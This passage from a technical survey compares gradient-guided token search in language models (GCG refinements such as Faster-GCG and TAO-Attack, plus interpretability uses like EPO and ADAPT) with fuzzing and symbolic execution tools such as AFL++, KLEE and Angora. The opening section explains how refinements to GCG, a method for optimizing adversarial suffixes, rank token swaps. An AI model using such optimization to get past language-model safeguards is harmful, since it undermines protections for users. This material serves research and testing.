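Other refinements try to improve the estimate itself, which is unreliable when two tokens are far apart. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the gradient's ordering of shortlisted tokens agreed with their true effects on the loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect, so the order within the shortlist was close to meaningless.

They add a penalty of λ times the distance between the two embeddings. In the example above, "sunny" has the better estimate, −2.0 against −1.0 for "warm", but it is 2.83 from "cold", while "warm" is 0.5 away. With λ = 0.5, the scores become −0.59 for "sunny" and −0.75 for "warm", so "warm" now ranks ahead of "sunny". In experiments on real models, the penalty raised agreement from 0.044 to 0.285.

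Faster-GCG also samples high-ranked tokens more often. It records the suffixes it has tested to avoid repeating them, since about 6% of GCG's trials were repeats. With all three changes, Li and colleagues cut the number of trials from 256,000 to 32,000 and the running time by a factor of seven.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness geometrically. The estimate multiplies the length of the move from a to b by how well the move lines up with the downhill direction, so a long move in a mediocre direction can outrank a short move in a good one. The method first shortlists tokens by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between the move and the downhill direction, which is 0.89 for "warm" and 0.32 for "sunny". It then samples from that shortlist, favouring tokens with larger estimated drops. Dividing by distance, as the cosine does, and subtracting a distance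 penalty both favour swaps for which the estimate is more likely to hold.

The figure of 0.044 understates how useful the gradient is, because it compares only tokens already in the top 256 of the vocabulary. A measure can separate promising tokens from hopeless ones even if it cannot order the promising ones. Cardoso and colleagues tested both abilities on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with a different objective. Within the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. When they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens the gradient rated highly.

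They also found many helpful swaps near the bottom of the gradient's ranking, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Missing these swaps may hurt the search. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) removed one token at a time from prompts that GCG had found and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Punctuation made up the largest share of the most influential tokens.

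### What else people use token search for

GCG works with any loss that the searcher can differentiate, so it has many uses besides attacks. Melamed and colleagues used it to find nonsense prompts that have the same effect on a model as ordinary sentences. For a model trained on children's stories, the nonsense equivalent of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". Such prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training data, and a simple classifier can distinguish them from natural text using the model's internal activity.

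*BayesPO* (2026) uses gradient-guided token swaps to write prompts for everyday tasks, scoring each prompt by how well it produces the desired outputs and how natural it sounds. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GCG to recover a text prompt from an image by searching for words whose embedding matched the image's.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) audited reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. They could score every one-token reply because even the larger vocabulary had only about 256,000 tokens. Two-token replies from that vocabulary would have meant more than 65 billion combinations, so they used GCG to search for longer replies.

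The most developed of these uses is feature visualization, in which researchers construct an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to learn what that part responds to. Researchers have done this with images for years. Thompson and colleagues adapted GCG to do it with text and called the method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). EPO maintains several prompts at once, each with a different balance between activating the target and reading like natural language. When they searched for text that would make the model produce "dog" as its next word, without allowing "dog" in the prompt, one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your".

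EPO also found inputs that a search through existing text would probably have missed. One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model, responded to "for example", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to odd combinations such as "i.e. for example". But the results depended heavily on the random starting point. Across 60 runs, this neuron's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

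*ContextBench* (2025) set up a standard test for this kind of search. Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address the search's dependence on its starting point. ADAPT first runs several separate beam searches, which build prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts with an even mix of GCG-style swaps and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions, keeping the groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest.

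ADAPT was tested on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B. A latent is a direction in the model's internal activity that a second network has identified, ideally one that represents a single concept. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%. It could also target two latents at once. A search that combined a latent for the Marvel films with one for magnets produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet".

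ADAPT's results cast doubt on EPO's emphasis on natural language. Thompson and colleagues wanted fluent prompts because people find gibberish hard to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found that it lowered the activations. Three raters who compared prompts for 60 latents did not find the penalized ones any clearer. Clearer prompts tended to have higher activations, which suggests that some unreadable prompts come from failed searches. The evidence is thin, since one of the raters was also an author, but it favours improving the search before trying to make the prompts more fluent.

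Token search takes less compute than scanning a large body of text when a researcher wants to study only a few latents. An ADAPT run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card, but token search has to start again for each latent. A single scan covers thousands of latents, so scanning takes less compute for a survey of the whole model.

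## The case for discrete exploration: fuzzers and constraint solvers

Token search needs a gradient because each trial is a forward pass through a large model, and there are far too many possible swaps to test. Trials on ordinary programs take much less compute. A fuzzer can often run hundreds or thousands of inputs per second on one processor core, so it can be useful even when nearly all of them find nothing. AFL and its successor AFL++ rely on this speed instead of gradients. KLEE and SAGE also work without gradients, but they run far fewer inputs and calculate each one exactly from the program's code.

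### The AFL loop

Michał Zalewski wrote AFL, short for American Fuzzy Lop, a breed of rabbit. Other developers now maintain AFL++. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes the main loop:

1. Load the seeds into a queue, which serves as the corpus.
2. Take the next input from the queue.
3. Trim it by deleting pieces, as long as the program still behaves in the same way.
4. Mutate it many times and run the program on each result.
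5. Add a result to the queue if it makes the program do something new.
6. Go back to step 2.

Trimming helps because programs read short files faster, and because a random change to a short file is more likely to hit a byte that matters.

Suppose the program reads image settings and the current input is `w=16;h=16`. The mutations in step 4 could include these:

| Mutation | What the fuzzer does | Possible result |
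|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | Inverts one or more neighbouring bits | `w=17;h=16` |
| Small addition | Adds or subtracts a small integer | `w=19;h=16` |
| Known value | Overwrites bytes with a value that often causes trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer | `w=1`, a zero byte, then `;h=16` |
| Dictionary | Inserts a term from a list of the format's keywords | `w=16;h=h=16` |
| Block edit | Deletes or copies a stretch of the input | `w=16;w=16;h=16` |
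| Splice | Joins parts of two saved inputs | `w=16;c=red` |
| Havoc | Stacks several random changes | `w=97;w=16;h=1` |

AFL originally started with a systematic pass that flipped every bit in turn and tried every small addition at every position. AFL++ now skips this pass by default because it is inefficient. In a sample status screen from the documentation, the fuzzer had made 27.4 million trials in eight and a half hours, about 890 per second. The systematic stages produced roughly one new queue entry per 38,000 trials, while havoc produced one per 10,500 and accounted for nine tenths of the entries. Single-bit flips did better than havoc per trial, at about one in 5,000, but each input has a limited number of bits to flip.

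### Deciding what counts as new

AFL measures edge coverage with a few instructions that it inserts at each branch point when compiling the program. Each block of code gets a random number. When the program jumps from one block to another, the inserted code combines their two numbers and adds one to the matching entry in a table of 65,536 counters. AFL++'s old design note gives the formula:

entry = current block XOR (previous block shifted right by one bit)

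XOR compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their bits differ. If block A is 1100 and block B is 1010, the formula for a jump from A to B gives 1010 XOR 0110 = 1100, which is entry 12. For a jump from B to A, it gives 1100 XOR 0101 = 1001, which is entry 9. Without the shift, both jumps would use entry 6, and the fuzzer could not tell them apart.

Two unrelated edges can still map to the same entry, and the fuzzer may then overlook one of them. According to the design note, this affects about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branch points and 30% in one with 50,000. AFL++'s *Best practices* describes the current default as "non-colliding", so the problem now mainly affects AFL and AFL++'s older settings.

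After each run, the fuzzer compares the table with a record of all earlier runs. It keeps an input that takes a new edge, or that takes a known edge a number of times that falls in a new range for that edge. The eight ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A block that runs twice instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. New inputs join the queue without replacing old ones, so the fuzzer can explore several incompatible features of a file format at once.

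In the design note's test on GNU patch, adding the counts to edge coverage raised the number of edges reached from 2,070 to 2,597, although that is only one program.

### Speed as a design principle

In AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, Zalewski argues that a clever method has to improve the search enough to make up for its running time. If an analysis makes each trial ten times as likely to find a bug but runs a hundred times slower, users are worse off. For example, suppose a plain fuzzer runs 1,000 trials per second and one in ten million finds a bug. It will find one about every three hours. The cleverer tool runs ten trials per second and one in a million finds a bug, so it needs about 28 hours.

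Zalewski's earlier tool, Bunny-the-fuzzer (2007), tried to work out how individual input bits affected the program's internal state. It was brittle, needed small adjustments for about half the programs, and did little better than brute force. Zalewski suspected that many academic tools, including those based on symbolic execution, had the same problem and would fail to find worthwhile bugs in software that others had already fuzzed well.

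AFL's developers therefore put much of their effort into making trials faster. Starting a program can take longer than processing a small input, since the operating system has to load the program and its libraries each time. AFL's fork server loads them once, pauses the program just before it begins its real work, and copies the paused program for each trial. With fast programs, trials usually run 1.5 to 2 times as quickly.

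Persistent mode also avoids most of the copying. The tester writes a loop around the function under test so that a single running program processes one input after another. *Best practices* reports a speedup of 2 to 20 times. But the tester must be able to reset the program's state completely between inputs, as AFL++'s instructions for persistent mode explain. If the first input changes a setting that the program never restores, the second input might crash the program only because of that setting, and the tester would be unable to reproduce the crash from the second input alone.

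Removing other delays can matter just as much. Sending each input through a real network connection makes fuzzing 10 to 20 times slower, so AFL++'s developers advise testers to change a network program to read input from memory. They say this change, combined with persistent mode, can make fuzzing a hundred times faster.

### The magic-number problem

Some comparisons block a fuzzer even when it runs faster. Many file formats contain fixed values, called magic numbers or magic bytes, that a program checks before it reads further. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that reads four characters and crashes if they spell "MAZE". The program compares the whole string at once, so "MXXX" produces the same coverage as "XXXX", and AFL discards it. Random guessing takes 256^4 tries on average, the same 4.3 billion as for a 32-bit integer, or 56 days at 890 trials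 per second.

Comparison splitting solves this by changing the program. AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation* describes a version in which the compiler splits one large comparison into a series of smaller ones, so the program checks for M, then A, then Z, then E. The fuzzer can then save partial matches, as in the earlier "bad!" example, and trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials.

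That figure applies only if the fuzzer is given the positions of the four bytes. Suppose instead that they are at unknown positions in a 1,000-byte file, and each trial changes one random byte to a random value. The chance of setting the next required byte correctly is 1 in 256,000, so all four take about a million trials. That is a thousand times as many as 1,024, but still only about 20 minutes at 890 trials per second.

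Steelix reduces the number of trials further by inferring the position. It counts how many bytes of a comparison match, starting from either end, and when a change raises the count, it concentrates on the neighbouring bytes. In the same example, it needs about 128,000 trials for the first match, because either the first or last letter will do, and then a few hundred for each remaining byte. On three real programs in which such comparisons are common, Li and colleagues found that it covered an average of 12.7% more lines of code than a version of AFL that also works on compiled programs.

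AFL++ also offers CmpLog, which copies the value a comparison requires into the input instead of guessing it. Programs often compare input bytes almost unchanged. CmpLog records both sides of each comparison, looks for one of them in the input, and substitutes the other. If the program compares "QXVB" with "MAZE", the fuzzer finds "QXVB" in the file, replaces it with "MAZE", and may pass the check on the next trial. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) explains that CmpLog can also try simple arithmetic and other transformations, in case the program alters the bytes slightly before comparing them.

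Taint tracking follows each input byte through the program to see which conditions it affects. This finds the relevant bytes more reliably but makes the program run much slower. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) combines taint tracking with gradient descent on the conditions.

Splitting and copying both fail on hashes. A hash function scrambles its whole input into a short number, so if a program compares the hash of a string with 666, no part of the string corresponds to any part of 666. Getting one byte of the hash right may require changing many bytes of the string, and getting the next byte right will probably undo the first. Li and colleagues made Steelix ignore comparisons of values that functions return, partly for this reason.

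### Solving for an input

A solver can deal with "MAZE" in one step, because the condition itself contains the answer. It is also useful when the right value depends on other parts of the input, as in this function with three branches:

```
void f(int x, int y) {
  if (x > 10)
    if (y == 2 * x)
      if (x + y > 100)
        crash();
}
```

Fewer than one in eight billion pairs of 32-bit integers reach the crash. Concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", finds one in four runs. The tool runs the program on actual values while also recording each condition in terms of the unknowns x and y:

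| Run | Input | Path constraint recorded | What the tool asks the solver for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | x ≤ 10 | x > 10 |
| 2 | x = 11, y = 0 | x > 10, y ≠ 2x | x > 10, y = 2x |
| 3 | x = 11, y = 22 | x > 10, y = 2x, x + y ≤ 100 | x > 10, y = 2x, x + y > 100 |
| 4 | x = 34, y = 68 | Crash | |

At each step, the tool keeps the conditions that led to the last branch and negates the condition at that branch. The solver must satisfy all these conditions at once, so it changes both x and y before the fourth run.

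A longer run gives the tool more conditions to negate. SAGE, Microsoft's concolic tool, negates every condition on a path one at a time, so a single slow symbolic run can yield hundreds or thousands of new inputs. On the animated-cursor code that Microsoft had already fuzzed without success, SAGE's first run recorded 341 conditions over about 1.3 million machine instructions. SAGE started from an ordinary cursor file, without any information about the format, and produced a file that triggered the vulnerability after 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core. It used 7,706 test cases, as many as AFL's sample run tried about every nine seconds.

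Microsoft went on to run SAGE for more than 400 machine-years on hundreds of Windows applications between 2007 and 2012, according to *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016). SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so the other methods had missed these bugs. This is strong evidence against Zalewski's suspicion that solvers would add little once software had been well fuzzed, although he pointed out that outsiders could not try SAGE because it was not public.

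KLEE, by contrast, is public and doesn't need a starting input. The tool, which Cadar, Dunbar and Engler describe in *KLEE*, begins by letting the input take any value. When both outcomes of a condition are possible, it copies the program's state and follows both. It also checks every dangerous operation on the way. At a division, for instance, it uses the solver to check whether the divisor could be zero, and if so, it produces an input that makes the divisor zero.

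Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 GNU Coreutils, a set of basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. KLEE's tests covered 84.5% of the lines, compared with 67.7% for the test suite the developers had written over fifteen years. The main runs reached 79.9% with only 3,321 test cases, about 37 per command, and extra runs that simulated system failures added the rest. On 15 of the commands, KLEE beat random testing by a wide margin. The random tester had no coverage feedback, however, so that result is only weak evidence of how KLEE would compare with AFL.

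KLEE found ten bugs that crashed these commands, and three of the bugs dated from at least 1992. One was in `pr`, which formats text for printing. `pr` replaces a tab with T − (position mod T) spaces, where T is the tab width. The programmers assumed that this number could never exceed T. But backspaces in the text can make the position negative, and in C the remainder is then negative too. With T = 8 and a position of −7, the result is 8 − (−7) = 15, so `pr` writes 15 characters into space for 8. A fuzzer could trigger this bug by chance if it combined enough backspaces with a tab, but its edge coverage would not increase as its inputs got closer to doing so.

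### Path explosion and other limits

The number of paths through a program can grow much faster than the number of edges. Suppose a program makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, each about a different byte of input. It has 2^30 paths, or 1,073,741,824, and a tool that examined one per second would need 34 years to examine them all. Yet the decisions have only 60 outcomes in total, and two inputs can cover them all, one that makes every answer yes and one that makes every answer no. If a loop makes one such decision for each byte of a file, each extra byte doubles the number of paths.

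AFL avoids path explosion by not recording whole paths, and its queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. But it discards inputs that combine familiar edges in a new way, so covering all 60 outcomes in the 30-decision program may not reveal a crash that depends on a particular combination of them. KLEE keeps separate paths. When Cadar and colleagues ran it on the Coreutils commands with a one-gigabyte memory limit, the number of unfinished paths peaked at an average of 51,385 per command. The highest peak was 95,982, for `hostid`, a simple command that prints a number identifying the computer.

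KLEE therefore has to choose which path to extend. It is built on exact reasoning, but it makes this choice by alternating between two rules of thumb. One starts at the beginning of the program and picks a random direction at each fork, so that a loop producing thousands of paths doesn't crowd out the rest. The other favours paths that seem close to code no test has reached.

Solving is also slow. In a test of five-minute runs without KLEE's two main optimizations, the solver took 92% of the time. One optimization drops irrelevant conditions. If the conditions are i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, and the question is whether i can be 20, KLEE can leave out k > 0. The other reuses old answers. If i = 5, j = 8 satisfied one set of conditions, KLEE tries those values on a slightly larger set before calling the solver. Together, these cut the average number of solver calls from 13,717 to 699 and the running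 time for the same work from 300 seconds to 20.

These tricks don't help much when the condition is hard to solve. To satisfy a condition on a strong hash, the solver has to find an input with a given output, which hash functions are designed to prevent. Floating-point arithmetic and complicated uses of pointers are also hard for solvers. A concolic tool can sometimes avoid solving such an operation by using the value from the actual run, but it then explores only the paths compatible with that value.

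Programs also depend on files, networks and the operating system, whose code the tool usually doesn't analyse. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to imitate some 40 operating-system calls, including a simple file system with only one directory. They could also make calls fail, as happens when a disk is full. Simulating these failures raised overall coverage of Coreutils only from 79.9% to 84.5%, but it raised coverage of `pwd`, which prints the current directory, from 21.2% to 72.6%.

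### Hybrid tools

Fuzzers need little computation to get past loose conditions, and solvers can find the specific inputs that narrow conditions require, so several teams have combined them. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) uses the fuzzer AFL for most of its exploration. When AFL stops finding new coverage, Driller traces AFL's saved inputs symbolically and uses a solver to find inputs that take the branches AFL couldn't. AFL then uses these inputs to explore the code behind those branches. Because the solver handles only the few conditions that have stopped the fuzzer, Driller avoids most of the path explosion.

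The researchers tested the tool on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition for automatic bug-finding systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Driller* reports that it found as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team in the same time. AFL got stuck on 41 of the programs, but the solver produced useful new inputs for only 13 of them. The combination crashed six programs that neither technique could crash alone.

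The gain also looks small when both methods get the same hardware. *To DARPA, re CGC! CC*, a post to the Dailydave security mailing list signed by dave, quotes results that @Zardus had posted for 232 programs from the same competition. Six processor cores running AFL with a dictionary crashed 106 programs, while four cores of AFL and two of Driller crashed 111. Adding ten more cores for Driller raised this to 118, but @Zardus ran out of computing budget before testing AFL alone on 16 cores, so some of that increase may have come from the extra hardware.

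These programs were also small, and the organisers had written them for the contest. Later researchers found that on real software, such as the widely used image libraries libjpeg and libpng, the symbolic part of hybrid tools was often too slow to be useful, or could not process the code at all.

### Program testing in 2025 and 2026

AFL++ remains a standard tool and a common starting point for new research. Many of its users never run a full solver, because CmpLog and comparison splitting handle a large share of the narrow conditions that once required one. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs AFL++ and other coverage-guided fuzzers continuously on open-source projects, so developers can learn of a new fault soon after they introduce it.

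Much current research keeps the basic loop and tries to choose its trials better. An adaptive scheduler tracks which kinds of seeds or mutations have recently worked well and uses them more. *AdaRare* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts several of AFL++'s settings at once. Every five seconds, its scheduler measures progress in six ways, including the rate of new coverage, the number of trials per second and the share of runs that time out. It then chooses one of five profiles, each a combination of settings such as how often to use dictionary terms, how many havoc changes to make and how strongly to favour new seeds. A sixth option picks among the profiles that have performed best.

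AdaRare reached a higher median edge coverage than ordinary AFL++ on all eight programs in the main test, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It also did better on all five programs in a follow-up test against AFL++ with CmpLog enabled, significantly so on four. The more informative comparison was with schedules that used the same profiles without learning, by keeping to one, picking at random or rotating through them. AdaRare had the higher median in all 15 of these comparisons, 13 of them significant, so the gain didn't come just from varying the settings. Ma and colleagues also used AdaRare to find five memory errors in device firmware, but they ran no other fuzzer there, so AFL++ might have found the same errors.

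Language models can search for failures without gradients or coverage. A model reads the source code as a human reviewer would, looks for a likely mistake, such as a length that the program never checks, and proposes an input to trigger it. For `if (x == 7) crash();`, the model can read the crashing input directly from the code. It could also have found the faulty assumption in `pr` if it had learned how C treats negative remainders. Running the program on the proposed input then shows whether it triggers the mistake, so a bad guess wastes little more than the time spent making it. In an early example from 2024, Google researchers reported that Big Sleep, an agent built on a language model, had found an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite that existing fuzzing had missed.

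Most published testing systems based on language models make little use of the exact analysis that KLEE and SAGE rely on. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) surveyed 55 studies and found that the systems typically give the model plain source text, then let it revise its tests using compiler errors and coverage. None combined detailed analysis of a program's structure with feedback from running it and from the engineers who review the results. The survey included only peer-reviewed work found by February 2026, so it probably lags behind how security teams now use these models.

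## The case for gradients in program testing: descending on a branch condition

Edge coverage records which branch a program took at a condition, but not how close it came to taking the other. Branch distance measures this, and search-based testing uses it as a loss, looking for inputs that lower it.

### Search-based testing

Using numerical search to satisfy branch conditions is older than fuzzing. *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data* (Miller and Spooner, 1976) proposed numerical maximization as a less resource-intensive alternative to symbolic execution, with a matrix routine and a sorting method as examples. The tester chose a path through the program, wrote out a version containing only that path, and replaced each condition with a number. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) gives the example of a == b, which becomes |a − b| = 0. A single function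 combined these numbers, and the search tried to raise its value, which was negative while any condition failed and positive once they all held.

This took a lot of manual work, since the tester also had to find suitable values for every input that wasn't a floating-point number. Korel's *Automated Software Test Data Generation* (1990) instead ran the original program and handled one condition at a time. McMinn illustrates the method with a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths a, b and c. Suppose the lengths are 10, 20 and 30, and the chosen path requires b > c. The distance is c − b = 10. Changing a by 1 doesn't affect the distance, lowering b increases it, and raising b by 1 reduces it, so the search raises b in larger steps until it reaches, say, 31.

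Korel's search only checks whether one distance is smaller than another, so it doesn't need gradients. But it can waste many runs on inputs that don't affect the condition. In an example with 103 input values, the search took 497 runs when it tried them in a fixed order, and 21 runs when Korel traced which inputs influenced each condition and tried the least disruptive ones first.

Branch distance is still in use. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) describes it as a common guide for generating tests. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) lists current search-based tools, including EvoSuite and Pynguin for unit testing and EvoMaster for web services. Search-based tools often use genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate a population of tests, instead of following a gradient.

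### How Angora estimates a slope

Angora brought gradient descent on these distances to fuzzing. Chen and Chen explain it with a program that reads 1,024 bytes, then two 32-bit integers, i and j, and tests whether i·i − 2j > 0. If the current input makes this false, Angora looks for one that makes it true:

1. **Track the bytes.** Angora runs the program once with taint tracking and learns that only bytes 1024 to 1031, counting from zero, reach the condition.
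2. **Group them into values.** The program reads these bytes four at a time, so Angora treats them as two integers. It works out whether each is signed from the instructions that use it.
3. **Turn the comparison into a function.** For a condition a > b, Angora uses f = b − a, which must fall below zero. Here f(i, j) = 2j − i².
4. **Estimate the slopes.** Angora adds 1 to one value, reruns the program and sees how much f changes. If the program takes another path and never reaches the condition, Angora tries subtracting 1. If that fails too, it sets the slope to zero.
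5. **Descend.** Angora moves each value against its slope and repeats from step 4 until the condition holds or time runs out. If every slope is zero, it jumps to different values and starts again.

Step 4 is a finite-difference estimate. Angora has no formula for what the program does to the input before the comparison, so it treats f as a black box and needs an extra run to estimate each slope, whereas one backward pass gives every slope of a neural network. The first two steps reduce the number of runs. Estimating a slope for every byte of the example input would take 1,032 extra runs, but tracking reduces that to eight, and grouping reduces it to two. Grouping also makes the slopes more useful, because when bytes are changed separately, adding 1 to the highest byte of a four-byte integer changes its value by 16,777,216.

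Suppose the search starts at i = 1 and j = 50, and each step subtracts the full slope:

| Run | i | j | f = 2j − i² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 99 | Condition false |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 96 | Slope for i is −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 51 | 101 | Slope for j is +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 48 | 80 | First step, still false |
| 5 | 5 | 48 | 71 | Slope for i is −9 |
| 6 | 4 | 49 | 82 | Slope for j is +2 |
| 7 | 13 | 46 | −77 | Second step, condition true |

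The exact slope for i is −2i, which equals −2 at the start. The estimate is −3 because it uses a step of one whole unit, but it has the correct sign, which is enough here.

Descent isn't really necessary for this condition, since about half of all random pairs of 32-bit integers satisfy it. It matters more for conditions that few inputs satisfy, especially equalities, where Angora lowers |a − b| to zero.

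### What Angora found

Chen and Chen tested Angora on LAVA-M, four Unix programs to which other researchers had added bugs. In `who`, which lists the users logged in to a computer, Angora found 1,541 bugs in 45 minutes, including 1,000 in the first five minutes. Steelix, the next best fuzzer, found 194 in five hours, and AFL found one. In the other three programs, Angora found every listed bug.

The figure for Steelix comes from its own developers' experiment, so the two tools ran on different machines. That can't explain an eightfold difference, but the test also favored Angora. Each added bug triggers only when a value matches a magic number, and the program computes some of these values instead of copying them from the input. Steelix could only put the magic number itself into the input, which doesn't help when the program transforms the input before the comparison.

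A second experiment isolated the effect of descent. Chen and Chen ran Angora for two hours on each of eight ordinary programs with three ways of choosing new values, always starting from the same inputs, which AFL had generated. The table gives the share of conditions each one solved:

| Program | Gradient descent | Magic-byte copying plus random mutation | Random mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xmlwf` | 97.0% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
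| `nm` | 80.2% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| `file` | 87.1% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| `jhead` | 97.6% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| `djpeg` | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| `size` | 54.3% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| `objdump` | 56.3% | 54.9% | 47.0% |
| `readpng` | 24.5% | 23.7% | 19.9% |

Descent solved the most conditions on all eight programs, but its lead over copying ranged from less than one percentage point on `readpng` to almost 16 on `xmlwf`. On average, random mutation solved 58% of conditions, copying 64%, and descent 72%. All three ran inside Angora, so random mutation probably benefited from byte tracking too.

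Using gradients did not slow Angora down much. It tracks bytes once per saved input, not on every trial, and it ran 63% to 99% as many inputs per second as AFL on these programs.

### Where descent fails

Descent fails on hashes, as splitting and copying do. Angora can still calculate a slope, but the slope doesn't predict the effect of any other change. Checksums stored in a file are easier. A PNG image contains a checksum for each block of data, and the program compares it with one that it computes. Changing the stored checksum by 1 changes the distance between the two by 1, so the search can leave the data alone and correct the checksum. Chen, Liu and Chen (2019) report in *Matryoshka* that descent solved this check in `readpng`. Their fuzzer, also called Matryoshka, is Angora's successor.

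**Flat regions.** McMinn gives an example like this:

```
int b = 0;
if (a > 0) b = a;
if (b >= 10) target();
```

At a = −10, b is 0 and the distance is 10. The distance is the same at −9 and −11, so the slope is zero. Jumping to a random value solves this, because about half of all values of a are positive. Random jumps don't help if the program sets k to 1 only when z − y == 56789 and later tests whether k == 1, because the distance for the second condition is 1 almost everywhere. The search has to work on the first condition instead, but ordinary byte tracking doesn't connect k to z and y, because the program never copies either of them into k.

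**Wraparound.** In the earlier example, let i be 20,000 and j be 250,000,000, so that f is 100 million. The slope for i is −40,001, and a full step takes i to 60,001, whose square is about 3.6 billion. That is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so on most machines the result wraps round to about −695 million, which raises f to about 1.2 billion. A smaller step, to i = 22,361, would have satisfied the condition without any change to j.

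Suppose a program checks that a == b, then b == c, then c < 0, and all three values are 10. Only c < 0 fails, but changing c alone makes b == c fail, so the program never reaches the last check. Chen and colleagues ran Angora on 13 programs and found that 58% to 96% of the conditions it failed to solve depended on earlier conditions in this way.

Matryoshka can combine such conditions into one function. For x < 2, x + y < 3 and y > 1, with whole numbers, the function is:

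g = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x + y − 2) + max(0, 2 − y)

Each term is zero when its condition holds. At x = 1 and y = 3, only the second condition fails, and g = 2. Both slopes are positive, so lowering x and y reduces g. Lowering each by 1 gives x = 0 and y = 2, where g = 0 and all three conditions hold.

Another of Matryoshka's strategies usually solved more conditions than the combined function did. It forces the program past the earlier conditions, solves the last one by descent, then works backwards through the others without changing the bytes it has already used. On `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, this solved 1,742 conditions that Angora couldn't, compared with 59 for the combined function. Even with all its strategies, Matryoshka solved only 5% to 44% of the dependent conditions that Angora had left unsolved, depending on the program. The combined function gets harder to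 minimise as the number of conditions grows, and in `tiff2ps`, which converts images, each dependent condition had 30 relevant earlier conditions on average.

### Copying the value instead of descending

Few of the later fuzzers in these comparisons still used gradients. Matryoshka did, and so did SLF, which needs no valid seed. SLF flips each input byte in turn to find the relevant ones, which takes one run per byte, then adjusts them with a gradient-based method.

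AFL++ instead adopted input-to-state matching, a technique from the fuzzer REDQUEEN, as the basis of CmpLog, which copies the value a comparison requires into the input. According to *Improving AFL++ CmpLog*, a shared table records the values from the last 256 executions of each comparison. Before matching, the fuzzer replaces input bytes with random ones, a step called colourization. A distinctive random value in the table can usually be traced to one place in the input, whereas a zero could have come from anywhere in a file full of zeros.

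Matching uses the same comparison as Angora but needs no gradient, and it did better on LAVA-M. REDQUEEN, which uses matching, found 2,462 bugs in `who`, compared with 1,541 for Angora and 2,432 for Matryoshka. By then, Chen and colleagues thought LAVA-M would soon stop being a useful benchmark, because the best fuzzers found nearly all of its bugs.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole*, provide a better comparison. They ran nine fuzzers on 21 real programs for 24 hours, five times each. Some of the fuzzers also ran with a dictionary of constants and keywords that a tool had extracted from the program's code. The average edge coverage was:

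| Fuzzer | Help with narrow conditions | Average edges |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | None | 4,626 |
| AFL++ | None | 4,749 |
| Angora | Gradient descent | 4,868 |
| AFL++ in REDQUEEN mode | Input-to-state matching | 4,963 |
| QSYM | Constraint solver | 5,067 |
| AFL | Dictionary | 5,094 |
| AFL++ | Dictionary | 5,195 |

Angora's average was slightly below input-to-state matching's, although Angora covered more edges on 12 of the 21 programs. Its results varied widely. It beat every other fuzzer in the table on `readelf`, which displays the structure of compiled programs, but did worst on the database engine SQLite. On `jhead`, which reads photo information, it covered 157 edges and AFL covered 156. Chen and Chen had reported that Angora covered more than twice as many lines as AFL on an earlier version of `jhead`, so Angora's advantage may depend heavily on the program version or the starting files.

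Wu and colleagues examined the equality conditions that plain fuzzers missed but the assisted ones solved, and found that 92.3% compared a value taken directly from the input with a constant. Copying does so well because that constant is already in the program, and a gradient adds nothing in these cases. Descent is more useful when a narrow condition depends on a value the program computes from the input in a more complicated way, but such conditions seem to be uncommon in ordinary software.

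Matching has weaknesses too. On `readelf`, it took 21 of the 24 hours and found only 21.5% of the edges. Wu and colleagues also checked 271 comparisons with constants that REDQUEEN mode had failed to satisfy. In each case, it had recorded the right constant but couldn't find where in the input to put it. Angora's fuller byte tracking would probably help more with finding that position than its gradients would.

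Wu and colleagues' own fuzzer, CDFuzz, collects the constants from equality conditions that an input has just failed and inserts them at random places in that input. It covered an average of 6,033 edges, 24% more than Angora, without tracking bytes or estimating slopes.

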